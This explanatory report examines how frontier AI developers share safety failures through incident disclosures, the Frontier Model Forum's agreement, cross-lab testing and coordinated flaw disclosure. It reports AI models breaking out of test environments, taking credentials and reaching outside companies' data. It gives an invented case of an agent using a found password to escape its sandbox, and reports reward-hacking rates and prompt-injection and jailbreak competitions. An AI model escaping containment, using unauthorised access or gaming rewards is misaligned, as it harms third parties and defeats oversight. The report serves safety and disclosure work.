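# How frontier AI developers share safety failures, and what holds them back

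## Why one developer's failure can warn the others

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They train their models in similar ways, test them for similar dangers and release them within months of one another. A safety failure at one company can therefore give the others early warning of the same problem, if they hear about it. The arrangements for sharing this information are new and range from voluntary agreements between companies to reporting laws in the European Union and California.

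A developer might test a new model's hacking ability on machines that should have no internet connection, and find that the model gets onto the internet anyway. Two rivals might be running much the same tests, a few weeks before releasing models of similar ability. The developer can repair its own test machines, but rivals who don't know about the failure will keep testing without repairing theirs.

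On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began the search on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had got into the real systems of outside organisations. Neither Anthropic nor the firm that supplied the test environments had noticed these incidents before the search.

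OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic something specific to look for, even though the two companies' failures had different causes. OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown software vulnerability, whereas Anthropic's went through a connection that should have been closed.

### Failures, near misses and flaws

A safety failure is an event or finding that shows that a model, its safeguards or its containment did not work as intended, whether or not anyone was harmed. Safeguards are the filters, monitors and trained refusals that keep people from putting a model to dangerous use. Containment is the set of barriers that limit what the model can reach. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, a model took login credentials from a real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. If the same model had got onto the internet but touched nothing, the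 incident would have been a near miss, which is a safety failure that could have caused serious harm but didn't.

A flaw is a repeatable weakness in a model or its safeguards, such as a security hole or a tendency to hide mistakes from the user. Unlike an incident, which is a single event, a flaw lasts until someone fixes it. Reports of flaws need more careful handling than reports of incidents, because anyone who learns of a flaw before it is fixed can exploit it.

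Official definitions of an AI incident are not settled. NIST, the US standards institute, has proposed two categories: attacks on an AI system, and harm that results from an AI system's use or failure. A malfunction that hurt nobody does not clearly fit either category. The definition of "frontier" is just as unsettled. Each law sets its own threshold, and according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), as of September 2026 the White House's planned framework for checking models before release still did not define which models it would cover.

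### Why failures recur across companies

The most general reason is that developers all use the same basic methods. They train a model on vast quantities of text and then reward it for behaviour that people or automated graders approve of. A slight error in the reward teaches the model slightly wrong behaviour. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) concludes that serious misalignment in any frontier model, meaning that the model pursues aims its developer did not intend, is evidence about how hard alignment is for every developer. A developer that expects its own model to be better aligned should explain why.

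That argument is theoretical, but researchers can measure how failures carry over by rerunning attacks on different models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people tried to subvert 13 leading models through material the models read while working, such as emails and web pages. Every model failed at least sometimes, and 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts succeeded. The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models. The 44 that had originally beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten the far weaker Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Opus 4.5, but they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models.

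Forty-four attacks is a small sample, and a contestant who found something that worked on one model could adapt it for the next, which would make attacks look more portable than they are. The models date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones. However, attacks do not work reliably even when repeated on the model they first beat (for the Claude and GPT families, they worked again at least half the time), so transfer rates of 44% to 81% are high by comparison. If the pattern holds, a successful attack on a well-defended model should worry every other developer, while the strongest developers may learn very little from an attack on a weak model.

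An earlier contest, reported in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), had similar results across 1.8 million attack attempts on 22 models. Attacks on the more robust models again transferred best to other models, and models from the same provider shared weaknesses. Most of the attacks, however, were specific to one model and one task. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 frontier models in 904 scenarios and found weakness against hostile inputs in every model family.

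Models' ordinary mistakes are also similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, among AI agents in financial markets, the failures of two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than those of two weaker models from the same company.

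This evidence is indirect, because a wrong exam answer is not a safety failure. Still, it suggests that models from different developers may not fail independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) treats the provider's name as a weak guide to independence for the same reason.

Some failures recur across developers because they hire the same outside firms to test their models. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with one such firm, Irregular. The developers pointed to a misconfiguration, and Irregular stressed that no model had escaped from a sandbox (a sealed test environment). The trade outlet ComplexDiscovery identifies the OpenAI case as one that the company reported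 on 4 August, two weeks after its disclosure about Hugging Face. A fault in a testing firm's set-up can affect every developer that relies on it, however different their models are, and the firm may be better placed than any developer to warn the others.

Other failures are specific to one developer. A bug in one company's own software will not affect companies that do not use it, and safety training differs enough between developers to affect how vulnerable their models are. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2, although the two models had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) likewise found that models with similar capability scores differ in safety from one organisation to another. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds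 a statistical objection, showing that whether models agree "too much" depends on how one defines independence and on which models and questions one compares.

A rival's failure therefore gives a developer reason to check for the same problem in its own systems, though it doesn't prove the problem is there. The less effort the check takes, the stronger the reason to do it. Anthropic's search found all three incidents within two days, and a search that short is worth doing even if the chance of a match is modest. Checking whether training has left a model with a hidden bad habit would take longer, and a developer might reasonably want more detail before starting.

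### Sharing, reporting and response

Discussions of such warnings often conflate three activities that the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates. The Forum is the industry non-profit through which member developers share safety information under a voluntary agreement they signed in March 2025. The last column of the table applies these distinctions to the plain case above.

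| Activity | Timing | Direction | Purpose | In the plain case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Continuous | Several ways, among developers, researchers and governments | Learning and prevention | The developer advises its rivals to check their test machines |
| Incident reporting | After an event, within a set period | Usually one way, from company to authority | Awareness and oversight | The developer notifies a regulator, if the event meets the legal criteria |
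| Incident response | In real time, once someone has identified the incident | Depends on the incident | Containment and repair | The developer cuts the connection and helps anyone whose systems the model entered |

Confusing these activities causes practical problems. Companies share freely only if they trust that doing so will not expose them to penalties, and the Frontier Model Forum argues that they will withhold information if taking part in a sharing scheme can trigger a legal duty to report. It also warns that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond. The Forum keeps the activities separate in its own work, and said in slides for a May 2026 NIST workshop that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting.

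The division between mandatory and voluntary reporting matters most for near misses. Many will fall below the threshold of a reporting law, and the Forum thinks voluntary channels suit them better, since a very broad duty would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. The Forum's members would have to file those reports, so they have an interest in narrow duties, but the concern about volume is fair. Under a narrow duty, nobody outside the company hears of a near miss unless the company volunteers it, so rivals might get no warning of a failure that did no damage.

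Two papers take positions in between. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries, leaves it to the system's designer to decide whether to include near misses and how far a risk must have materialised to be reportable. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that developers include any worrying autonomous behaviour in their reports on internal use, with a deliberately low threshold.

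### Who can act on a warning

Rivals, authorities, affected third parties and the public can all act on a warning, but they need different things from it. A rival needs enough technical detail to test its own models. An authority can compare reports from several developers, which no single company can do, and notice a common cause, such as a shared supplier. Affected third parties need to know quickly which of their systems a model entered. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure, the two it had reached had not detected the intrusions themselves. The public, which includes customers and independent researchers, can judge how a company behaved, but a public notice also reaches attackers, which is a serious drawback while a flaw is unfixed.

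One notice may serve several of these groups, as when Anthropic acted on a public disclosure by OpenAI. A notice can also easily reach one group and miss another. After their competition, Dziemian and colleagues gave the full set of attacks to the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Developers did not receive the attacks on rivals' closed models, even though the organisers found that the attacks that had beaten the most robust closed model were the most likely to work on other developers' models.

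### Where the time goes

The warning delay is the time from a safety failure to when someone tells another party that could act on it. It has three stages: someone detects the failure, the developer decides it is serious enough to pass on, and the developer sends the notice. The warning can't prevent anything until the recipient acts on it, which takes more time.

Anthropic took much longer to detect its incidents than to disclose them. The earliest happened in April, and the company found them in late July, at least twelve weeks later. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, three days after it had identified all the incidents, and published its account on 30 July. Anthropic says it would have found the problem sooner if it had checked every route to the internet before the tests and monitored the logs live.

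The decision stage can take longer when a company wants to understand an event before disclosing it. California's law requires developers to report what it calls critical safety incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists three headings, in order, under its procedure for these incidents: detection and triage; investigation, mitigation and response; and external reporting. A company that worked strictly in that order would tell outsiders nothing until its investigation was well advanced.

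A legal deadline can shorten this middle part of the sequence. If the deadline runs from discovery, the developer has to decide and send its notice within a set time. This does little to speed up detection, since a company cannot report what it has not noticed. In Anthropic's case, such a deadline could have shortened the roughly three months by three days at most. To speed up detection, a law would have to require something else, such as monitoring during tests or regular review of the logs. There is also a limit to how short the deadline can be. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reports will be premature and unreliable if a deadline assumes that the analysis of causes is already finished. A law could avoid this problem by requiring the basic facts at once and the analysis later.

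A deadline also has little effect on the last stretch. A duty to tell an authority within a set number of days does not oblige the authority to act or to tell anyone else. If it keeps the report to itself, the two rivals in the plain case continue their tests, however promptly the report arrived.

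## The case for confidential sharing among developers

A developer can warn rivals most quickly by telling them directly and in private, and the Frontier Model Forum exists partly to make this possible. The Forum argues that sharing depends on trust, because a company gives away what it has learned expecting to learn something in return. But if a company admits a failure, a regulator might fine it, someone the failure harmed might sue it, or a rival might use the admission to win its customers. The Forum holds that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear any of these outcomes, and that uncertainty about what the law allows makes the problem worse.

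Confidentiality reduces these risks, because a company can tell other developers' safety teams without telling customers or the press. It may also improve the notice. A company that writes only for fellow engineers can send a log it doesn't yet understand, guess at the cause, and admit that the problem may be wider than it looks. Lawyers and press officers usually want to review a public statement, which takes time and tends to remove these details.

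Some information is also too dangerous to publish, such as a working jailbreak, a repeatable technique for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The Frontier Model Forum takes a similar view of some biological safety test results. According to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), developers would publish some results, show others only to trusted experts, and keep the rest to themselves.

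### From mandate to agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Their joint announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, gave it the task of setting up "trusted, secure mechanisms for sharing information" among companies, governments and others. They said it would follow the cybersecurity industry's practices for responsible disclosure. Three months later, the founders appointed its first executive director, Chris Meserole, and announced a $10 million fund for safety research, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

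Sharing began with material that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, and when OpenAI published its threat reports, the Frontier Model Forum alerted researchers doing similar work at the other companies. Meanwhile, it spent about a year working out with members' experts and lawyers what rivals could exchange and what legal protection they would need. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all the members signed the resulting agreement in March 2025, which was 20 months after the founders had set the task.

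In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reporting that members had begun exchanging information under the agreement and that it wanted to bring in other companies. In May, the Forum still described the sharing among its six members as a pilot.

The Forum is small, and its members control it. Their representatives sit on its board and their fees pay for its work, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, which had to cover research and guidance as well as sharing. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a company that wants to join must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale and that it has safety reviews that can delay or stop a release, and it must commit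 to at least three years of financial support. A company somewhat behind the leaders could still qualify, because a model counts as "frontier" if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

### What members may share, and what they may do with it

The agreement deliberately covers only information about serious dangers to national security and public safety that are specific to frontier AI, such as help with biological weapons or advanced hacking. The Forum reasons that a narrow agreement brings together the teams that work on a given problem and sends them only what they can use, rather than the large amount of trivial information they would get under a broad one.

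An invented case helps show where the limits are. A developer gives an agent, a model that carries out computer tasks by itself, some software to repair in a sealed test environment. While reading through files, the agent finds a password that an engineer left there, uses it to log in to the developer's own cloud account, and continues working from a machine outside the sealed environment. The next morning an engineer notices and shuts the machine down. The agent has done no damage.

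| Category in the agreement | The Forum's examples | Does the case fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws in frontier models | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, data poisoning | Partly. The agent's readiness to use a password it found is a weakness in the model, but the stray password is a weakness in the test set-up |
| Threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them | Threat actors, methods of attack, technical signs of an attack | No. Nobody attacked the model |
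| Capabilities of concern | Help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, model autonomy | Yes, if the escape took skill. Less clearly, if the agent only used what lay in its path |

A developer could report this case under model autonomy, but one that preferred to keep quiet could find reasons to. The Forum's examples of vulnerabilities mostly concern people who trick or corrupt a model, and this model acted without any such prompting. The agent also demonstrated less capability by using a stray password than it would have by breaking in without one. The company could also call the stray password an ordinary security lapse that has nothing to do with frontier AI.

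Still, rivals could most easily check for the careless version of the escape, which resembles Anthropic's incidents. The agreement's categories best cover what outsiders do to models and what models can do. A separate category for containment failures would leave less room for argument about whether the agreement covers them.

The agreement permits a member that receives the report to use it in nine ways, all for safety or security. For monitoring and vulnerability assessment, the member could search its own logs for agents that had used credentials nobody gave them, and clear stray passwords out of its test machines. For model evaluation, it could rebuild the scenario as a test for its next model. Safe development includes synthetic training data, so the member could write examples in which an agent finds a password and leaves it alone. For incident response, it could prepare a procedure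 for cutting off an escaped agent. The other permitted uses are threat detection, safeguards, safety research and internal guidance.

The recipient would not be allowed to use the log to make its own agent better at navigating a network, or to show it to customers choosing between the two companies. These limits protect the sender but would be hard to enforce. An engineer who has read how a rival's agent escaped will still know it when she returns to work on her own company's agent, and the log could be used to train a model either to avoid the behaviour or to become better at it. The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges secure and confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The February update and the May brief describe these arrangements only in general terms, so an outsider cannot easily judge how well they would work.

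Suppliers may also miss warnings, because only member companies take part in the agreement as announced. If the stray password had come from an outside testing firm's standard set-up, that firm would need the warning most, but the developer would have to send it separately.

### What members have shared

According to the February update, members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum has also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, requests that could help either a legitimate researcher or an attacker in biology or computer security. In May, the Forum added that shared information had led to concrete improvements at member companies. If these accounts are right, the channel works for at least some kinds of flaw. However, they come from the Forum itself and include no example that an outsider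 could check.

The best-documented case is about model copying. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg story from April 2026, people familiar with the matter said the three companies were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, so that it gains the older model's abilities at much lower cost. Developers often distill their own models. Distillation is adversarial when an outsider does it on a large scale in breach of the developer's terms of service, as the US companies accuse several Chinese firms of doing. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

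The companies had money at stake. The same story cited an estimate by US officials that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit each year. There is also a safety argument, which Meserole (2026) put to a congressional subcommittee in June in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*. Distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards, so if the copier releases the new model openly, anyone can use those abilities without restriction. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that senior Trump administration officials described the copying as theft and unfair competition, but it treats national security as the better reason to act.

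This sharing can still have some value for safety, but its commercial motive limits what one can infer from it. A company that warns its rivals about suspicious accounts is reporting somebody else's misconduct, so it admits no failure and gives up little. All the members gain if the copying stops. A company that reports its own agent's escape bears all the embarrassment, while its rivals get most of the benefit. The distillation work therefore shows that competitors can run a confidential channel when their interests coincide, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would do when those interests diverge.

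Although the companies' interests aligned, Bloomberg's sources said that sharing about distillation remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed. Companies might share even less about safety failures, where their motive is weaker, though a technical notice about a containment failure could raise fewer antitrust concerns than joint action against a competitor.

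The jailbreak collections are better evidence that members will report their own weaknesses, since each entry may record a safeguard that failed. But jailbreaks are easier to share than an account of an escape, because developers expect them and outsiders find and publish many of them anyway.

The incidents of July 2026 were a harder test of the agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic had both been parties to it for almost 16 months when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but OpenAI's public disclosure prompted Anthropic's search. OpenAI may also have sent a confidential notice, which neither company would necessarily mention.

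### Direct cooperation between laboratories

Developers can also work together directly, without the Forum. In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's publicly released models, and they published the results that August. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the tests could run. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for behaviour such as flattery, help with misuse and attempts at self-preservation. OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed their instructions, resisted jailbreaks, invented facts or schemed against their users.

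Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic judged OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to be at least as well aligned as its own, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with harmful requests. It saw some flattery in every model from both companies except o3. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed the order of priority among their instructions well but resisted jailbreaks somewhat less well than o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions designed to provoke made-up answers, which kept errors down but made the models less useful. OpenAI cautioned against treating the results as an exact comparison, because each company knew its own models far better than the other's.

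This design avoids a basic problem with voluntary sharing, which is that a company reporting its own flaws can leave out the embarrassing ones or may never have noticed them. A rival has no reason to be lenient, and with different tests it may check for problems the developer did not. However, the exercise covered models already on sale, so any warning came after release. It could not have revealed an escape inside either company, because neither shared its internal test records with the other. It also depended on both companies agreeing to take part.

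In September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, told reporters that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He compared the work to airlines helping one another on safety and said that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver. By contrast, the Forum's Meserole had told Congress in June that sharing within the industry depends on clear guidance about antitrust and export law. Lehane did not say what the three companies had exchanged, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately comment.

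Later that month, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the same three companies were planning a safety standards body without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The model is FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Unlike the planned body, FINRA answers to a federal regulator. Setting standards is different from passing on warnings, but a standards body could make sharing a condition of membership, which the Forum's voluntary agreement does not.

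### No duty, no figures and few members

A member of the Forum can receive other companies' reports for years and contribute little. Even in a group of six, the others can notice a missing report only if they know there was something to report. Otherwise, they can't tell a company that is keeping quiet about an escape from one whose agents have never escaped, so they don't know to stop sharing with it.

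The Forum replies that companies would share less freely under a legal duty. This is plausible for early and uncertain signals, since a company might wait until its lawyers were satisfied. It is less persuasive for serious failures, because companies have the most reason to stay silent about those, and goodwill among competitors is a weak incentive to disclose them. The two approaches could also be combined, with a law covering only the worst events and voluntary sharing covering the rest.

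The second objection is that outsiders cannot tell how well the channel works. The Forum's annual report states that one round of research grants went to 12 recipients and the next to 11, but its page on information sharing contains no numbers. The February update gives neither a count of reports nor the time between a discovery and a notice. In May the Forum said it would share more lessons "over the coming months", but as of September 2026 its *Publications* list had no later progress update on the agreement.

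The Forum can reasonably keep the contents of notices secret, but it could publish the number sent each year, the median number of days each took and the share that led a recipient to change something, without revealing any company's flaw. With only six members, a careful reader might sometimes guess who had sent what, but publishing only annual figures would make this difficult.

Without such figures, the only evidence is indirect. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, ran 1,500 attacks built from publicly known jailbreak techniques on each of four leading models. It found no "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks most harmful requests in a field, in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but 249 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three companies are parties to the same agreement. Google could already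 learn of the techniques without a confidential channel, so sharing more attacks would probably not have closed the gap, though sharing defences might have.

Other results suggest that members can learn from one another. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which covers tests by the safety company Gray Swan, reports rates of "reward hacking", in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranked first at resisting malicious instructions hidden in what a model reads. The reward hacking comparison is somewhat unfair to Google because Flash is its lighter line of models, but the gap is wide enough that the companies still have plenty to share.

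A common scale for flaws would make useful figures easier to produce. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released a draft scale in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Assessors score a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four points: how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how wide a range of attacks it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, advises against relying on the scale yet. Once the scale is final, members could report how many critical jailbreaks they had exchanged and how quickly. The scale applies only to jailbreaks that help with hacking, so it would not cover the case of the agent that found a password.

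The third objection is that some of the developers that most need the group's warnings are outside it and cannot receive them. The six companies that Meserole named in June 2026 are the same six that belonged in May 2024. They do not include xAI, Europe's Mistral or any Chinese developer. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks in the fourth model it tested, xAI's Grok 4.5. The membership rules may help keep such developers out, because a company without a good safety record does not qualify.

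The argument for a small group is that trust grows more easily in it. Each new member could leak secrets, and a company may reasonably hesitate to describe a dangerous weakness to a rival that is careless with its own. Meserole also urged Congress to strengthen existing channels before creating new institutions, arguing that it is quicker to build on trusted relationships. That advice favours the Forum, but it may still be right. Chinese developers face a greater obstacle because members use the same channel to catch some of them copying models.

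The Forum said in February that it would try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and in May that it was still working on this. It had not announced any such participant by the time it released its jailbreak scale. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI supplied statements for that release, but Meta did not. The missing statement is poor evidence that Meta has left the Forum, which has not announced any departures.

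Some companies outside the Forum have formed their own group. Nvidia, the chip maker, announced the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026, days after the Hugging Face incident, to develop and share tools for AI safety and cyber defence. The alliance has more than 100 members, including Mistral and Hugging Face, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are not among them. Microsoft belongs to both groups and could in principle pass warnings between them, but the Forum's rules would stop it from sharing a confidential report. The alliance faces the same doubt as the Forum about whether members would share with their rivals. Asked about this, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said that the alliance's success depended on the people taking part, and that somebody would always ask whether sharing was best for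 their own company.

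## The case for coordinated disclosure of flaws found by outsiders

A developer can keep quiet about a flaw it finds in its own model, but an outsider who finds one can tell rivals or publish it. Software companies faced this problem decades ago and settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publishes after an agreed time. AI developers have adopted the practice mainly for security holes in their software. Some researchers want them to extend it to flaws in the models themselves, and want each report to reach every company whose model has the flaw.

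### How disclosure works in software

Suppose a researcher discovers that a popular program lets strangers read private files. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The researcher reports the bug privately to the vendor, the company that makes the program, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce it.
2. The engineers triage the report. They check that the bug is real and new, and judge how much damage it could do.
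3. They write and test a fix, which is often a small change to the code.
4. Meanwhile, both sides keep the bug secret. This period is called the embargo, and an agreed end date stops the vendor from delaying for ever.
5. The vendor releases the fix, and the researcher can publish. The bug receives a public identifier, so that everyone who uses the program can tell which bug a notice refers to.

The standard identifier is a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, from a catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE manages. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) explains that an entry now normally comes with the standard names of the affected products, the type of weakness and a severity score. A company can use the product names to check whether it is at risk.

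Sometimes several vendors have the same bug, for instance because their products share a component. If one vendor released its fix early, attackers could study the fix and exploit the bug in the others' products. A coordinator can prevent this by telling all the vendors privately and agreeing with them on one date for releasing their fixes. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University does this for software through its online platform, VINCE.

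Coordinated disclosure also helps the researcher, since a private report is evidence of good faith if the vendor threatens to sue. The US Food and Drug Administration now expects makers of medical devices to run disclosure programmes, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to do so.

### Why models are harder

Triage is harder with a model because the same prompt can produce a harmful answer once and a harmless one the next time. Cattell and colleagues compare this to a spam filter. Everyone expects a filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message has little value unless it reveals an easy method for getting any message past the filter. A useful report on a model therefore usually needs to show how often the problem occurs. Some failures deserve a report after a single occurrence, such as when Google's image classifier labelled a Black person a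 gorilla.

Fixing a flaw may mean retraining the model, changing its design or narrowing what the developer claims it can do. The fix may be incomplete, and the next model may have the same flaw. Most users reach commercial models over the internet and cannot see when the developer changes them. If an attack stops working, the finder may not know whether the developer fixed the flaw or the model happened to respond differently.

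Many model flaws are also not security vulnerabilities. The CVE catalogue covers weaknesses that damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, which roughly means they let someone read data, tamper with it or knock a system offline. A chatbot that explains how to culture a dangerous virus does none of these things. OpenAI can assign CVE numbers for its own products, but its November 2025 policy excludes jailbreaks, invented facts and other model safety flaws (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI also generally assigns no numbers to problems on its own servers, where its commercial models run. Two developers who want to share information about a jailbreak may therefore have no common name for it.

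A software coordinator can look up which products contain a faulty component. But when a flaw carries over between companies' AI models, there may be no shared component, so someone has to test each model to find out whether it is affected.

### What developers accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products, through August 2025. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that build foundation models, only 8% had no channel and about half mentioned AI flaws.

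The companies that mentioned AI flaws were selective about which reports they accepted. Nine of the ten policies that discussed model extraction (stealing a model by querying it) accepted reports of it, but only three of the 11 that discussed jailbreaks accepted reports of them. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes commercial sense, because a company loses its own property when its model is stolen, while a jailbreak mostly endangers other people.

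The companies gave technical reasons. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that it may be infeasible to prevent jailbreaks completely. The first argument holds for security, since a user who tricks a chatbot has not broken into anyone else's account, but it fails when the user wants help with a weapon, because that user could harm other people.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since added programmes for some of these flaws. A "bounty" programme is one that pays for valid reports.

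| Programme | What it covers | Jailbreaks | When the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty (rules as of November 2025) | Security holes in OpenAI's systems | Excluded | With OpenAI's permission, which it aims to give within 90 days |
| OpenAI safety bounty (March 2026) | Harmful actions by agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Excluded | Same basic rules as the security bounty |
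| OpenAI bio bounty (July 2026, by application) | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biology challenge | Up to $50,000 | Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic public bounty (May 2026) | Security holes in Anthropic's systems and code | Excluded, though Anthropic takes reports by email | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
| Anthropic model safety bounty (March 2026, by application) | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats | Up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |

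The safety bounty is the broadest of these. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads), but only if the attack works at least half the time. This rule spares OpenAI many weak reports, but it also excludes some dangerous attacks. An attacker who can send the same email to 10,000 people's agents will do a lot of damage with a method that works one time in ten.

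Legal protection is usually a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. OpenAI extends its promise to research on model flaws, even though its security bounty does not pay for them. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over vulnerability research that follows its policy, and reserves the sole right to judge whether a researcher acted in good faith. It does not say whether the promise covers someone who emails it a jailbreak. Among the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, 67% of those that mentioned AI flaws had a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the rest.

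Both companies aim to acknowledge a security report within three business days. Neither sets a deadline for the fix, so an outsider who gets a quick reply still has little idea how long the flaw will last.

Less detail is available on the other large developers. Piao and colleagues counted Google, Microsoft and Meta among the nine companies that most actively invited reports of AI flaws. Google had a separate channel for reporting ways to abuse its products. Microsoft published a severity scale for AI flaws and had revised its AI rules more often than anyone else.

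None of these programmes clearly commits a developer to warn its rivals. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems, including four run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They found little evidence that developers share outsiders' reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. The rules would often allow such sharing. Researchers who report to Anthropic give it the right to share the details with third parties as needed to address the flaw, and OpenAI may pass security reports to "relevant partners". Members of the Frontier Model Forum also exchange jailbreaks in confidence, and these may include some that outsiders sent them.

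Developers run separate programmes for bugs that their AI systems find in other people's software. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers these bugs, as does Gold Eagle, a US government clearinghouse described by Cybersecurity Dive. The deadlines for publication depend on who has the bug. According to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, the company aims to publish details of the most serious bugs it finds in other people's software after 30 days and of the rest after 45, or once a patch is out. A researcher who finds a bug in Anthropic's own systems has to wait for the company's written confirmation before publishing, and Anthropic sets no deadline for giving it.

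### Two proposals

Cattell and colleagues propose a version of coordinated disclosure designed for machine learning. They define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. The developer would have to state both in a model card, a public document that describes the model. The developer of an image generator might state that its pictures are safe for children, and the developer of a malware detector might give the rate at which it flags harmless files. Anyone who could show that the model did not meet the claims in its card would have a valid report.

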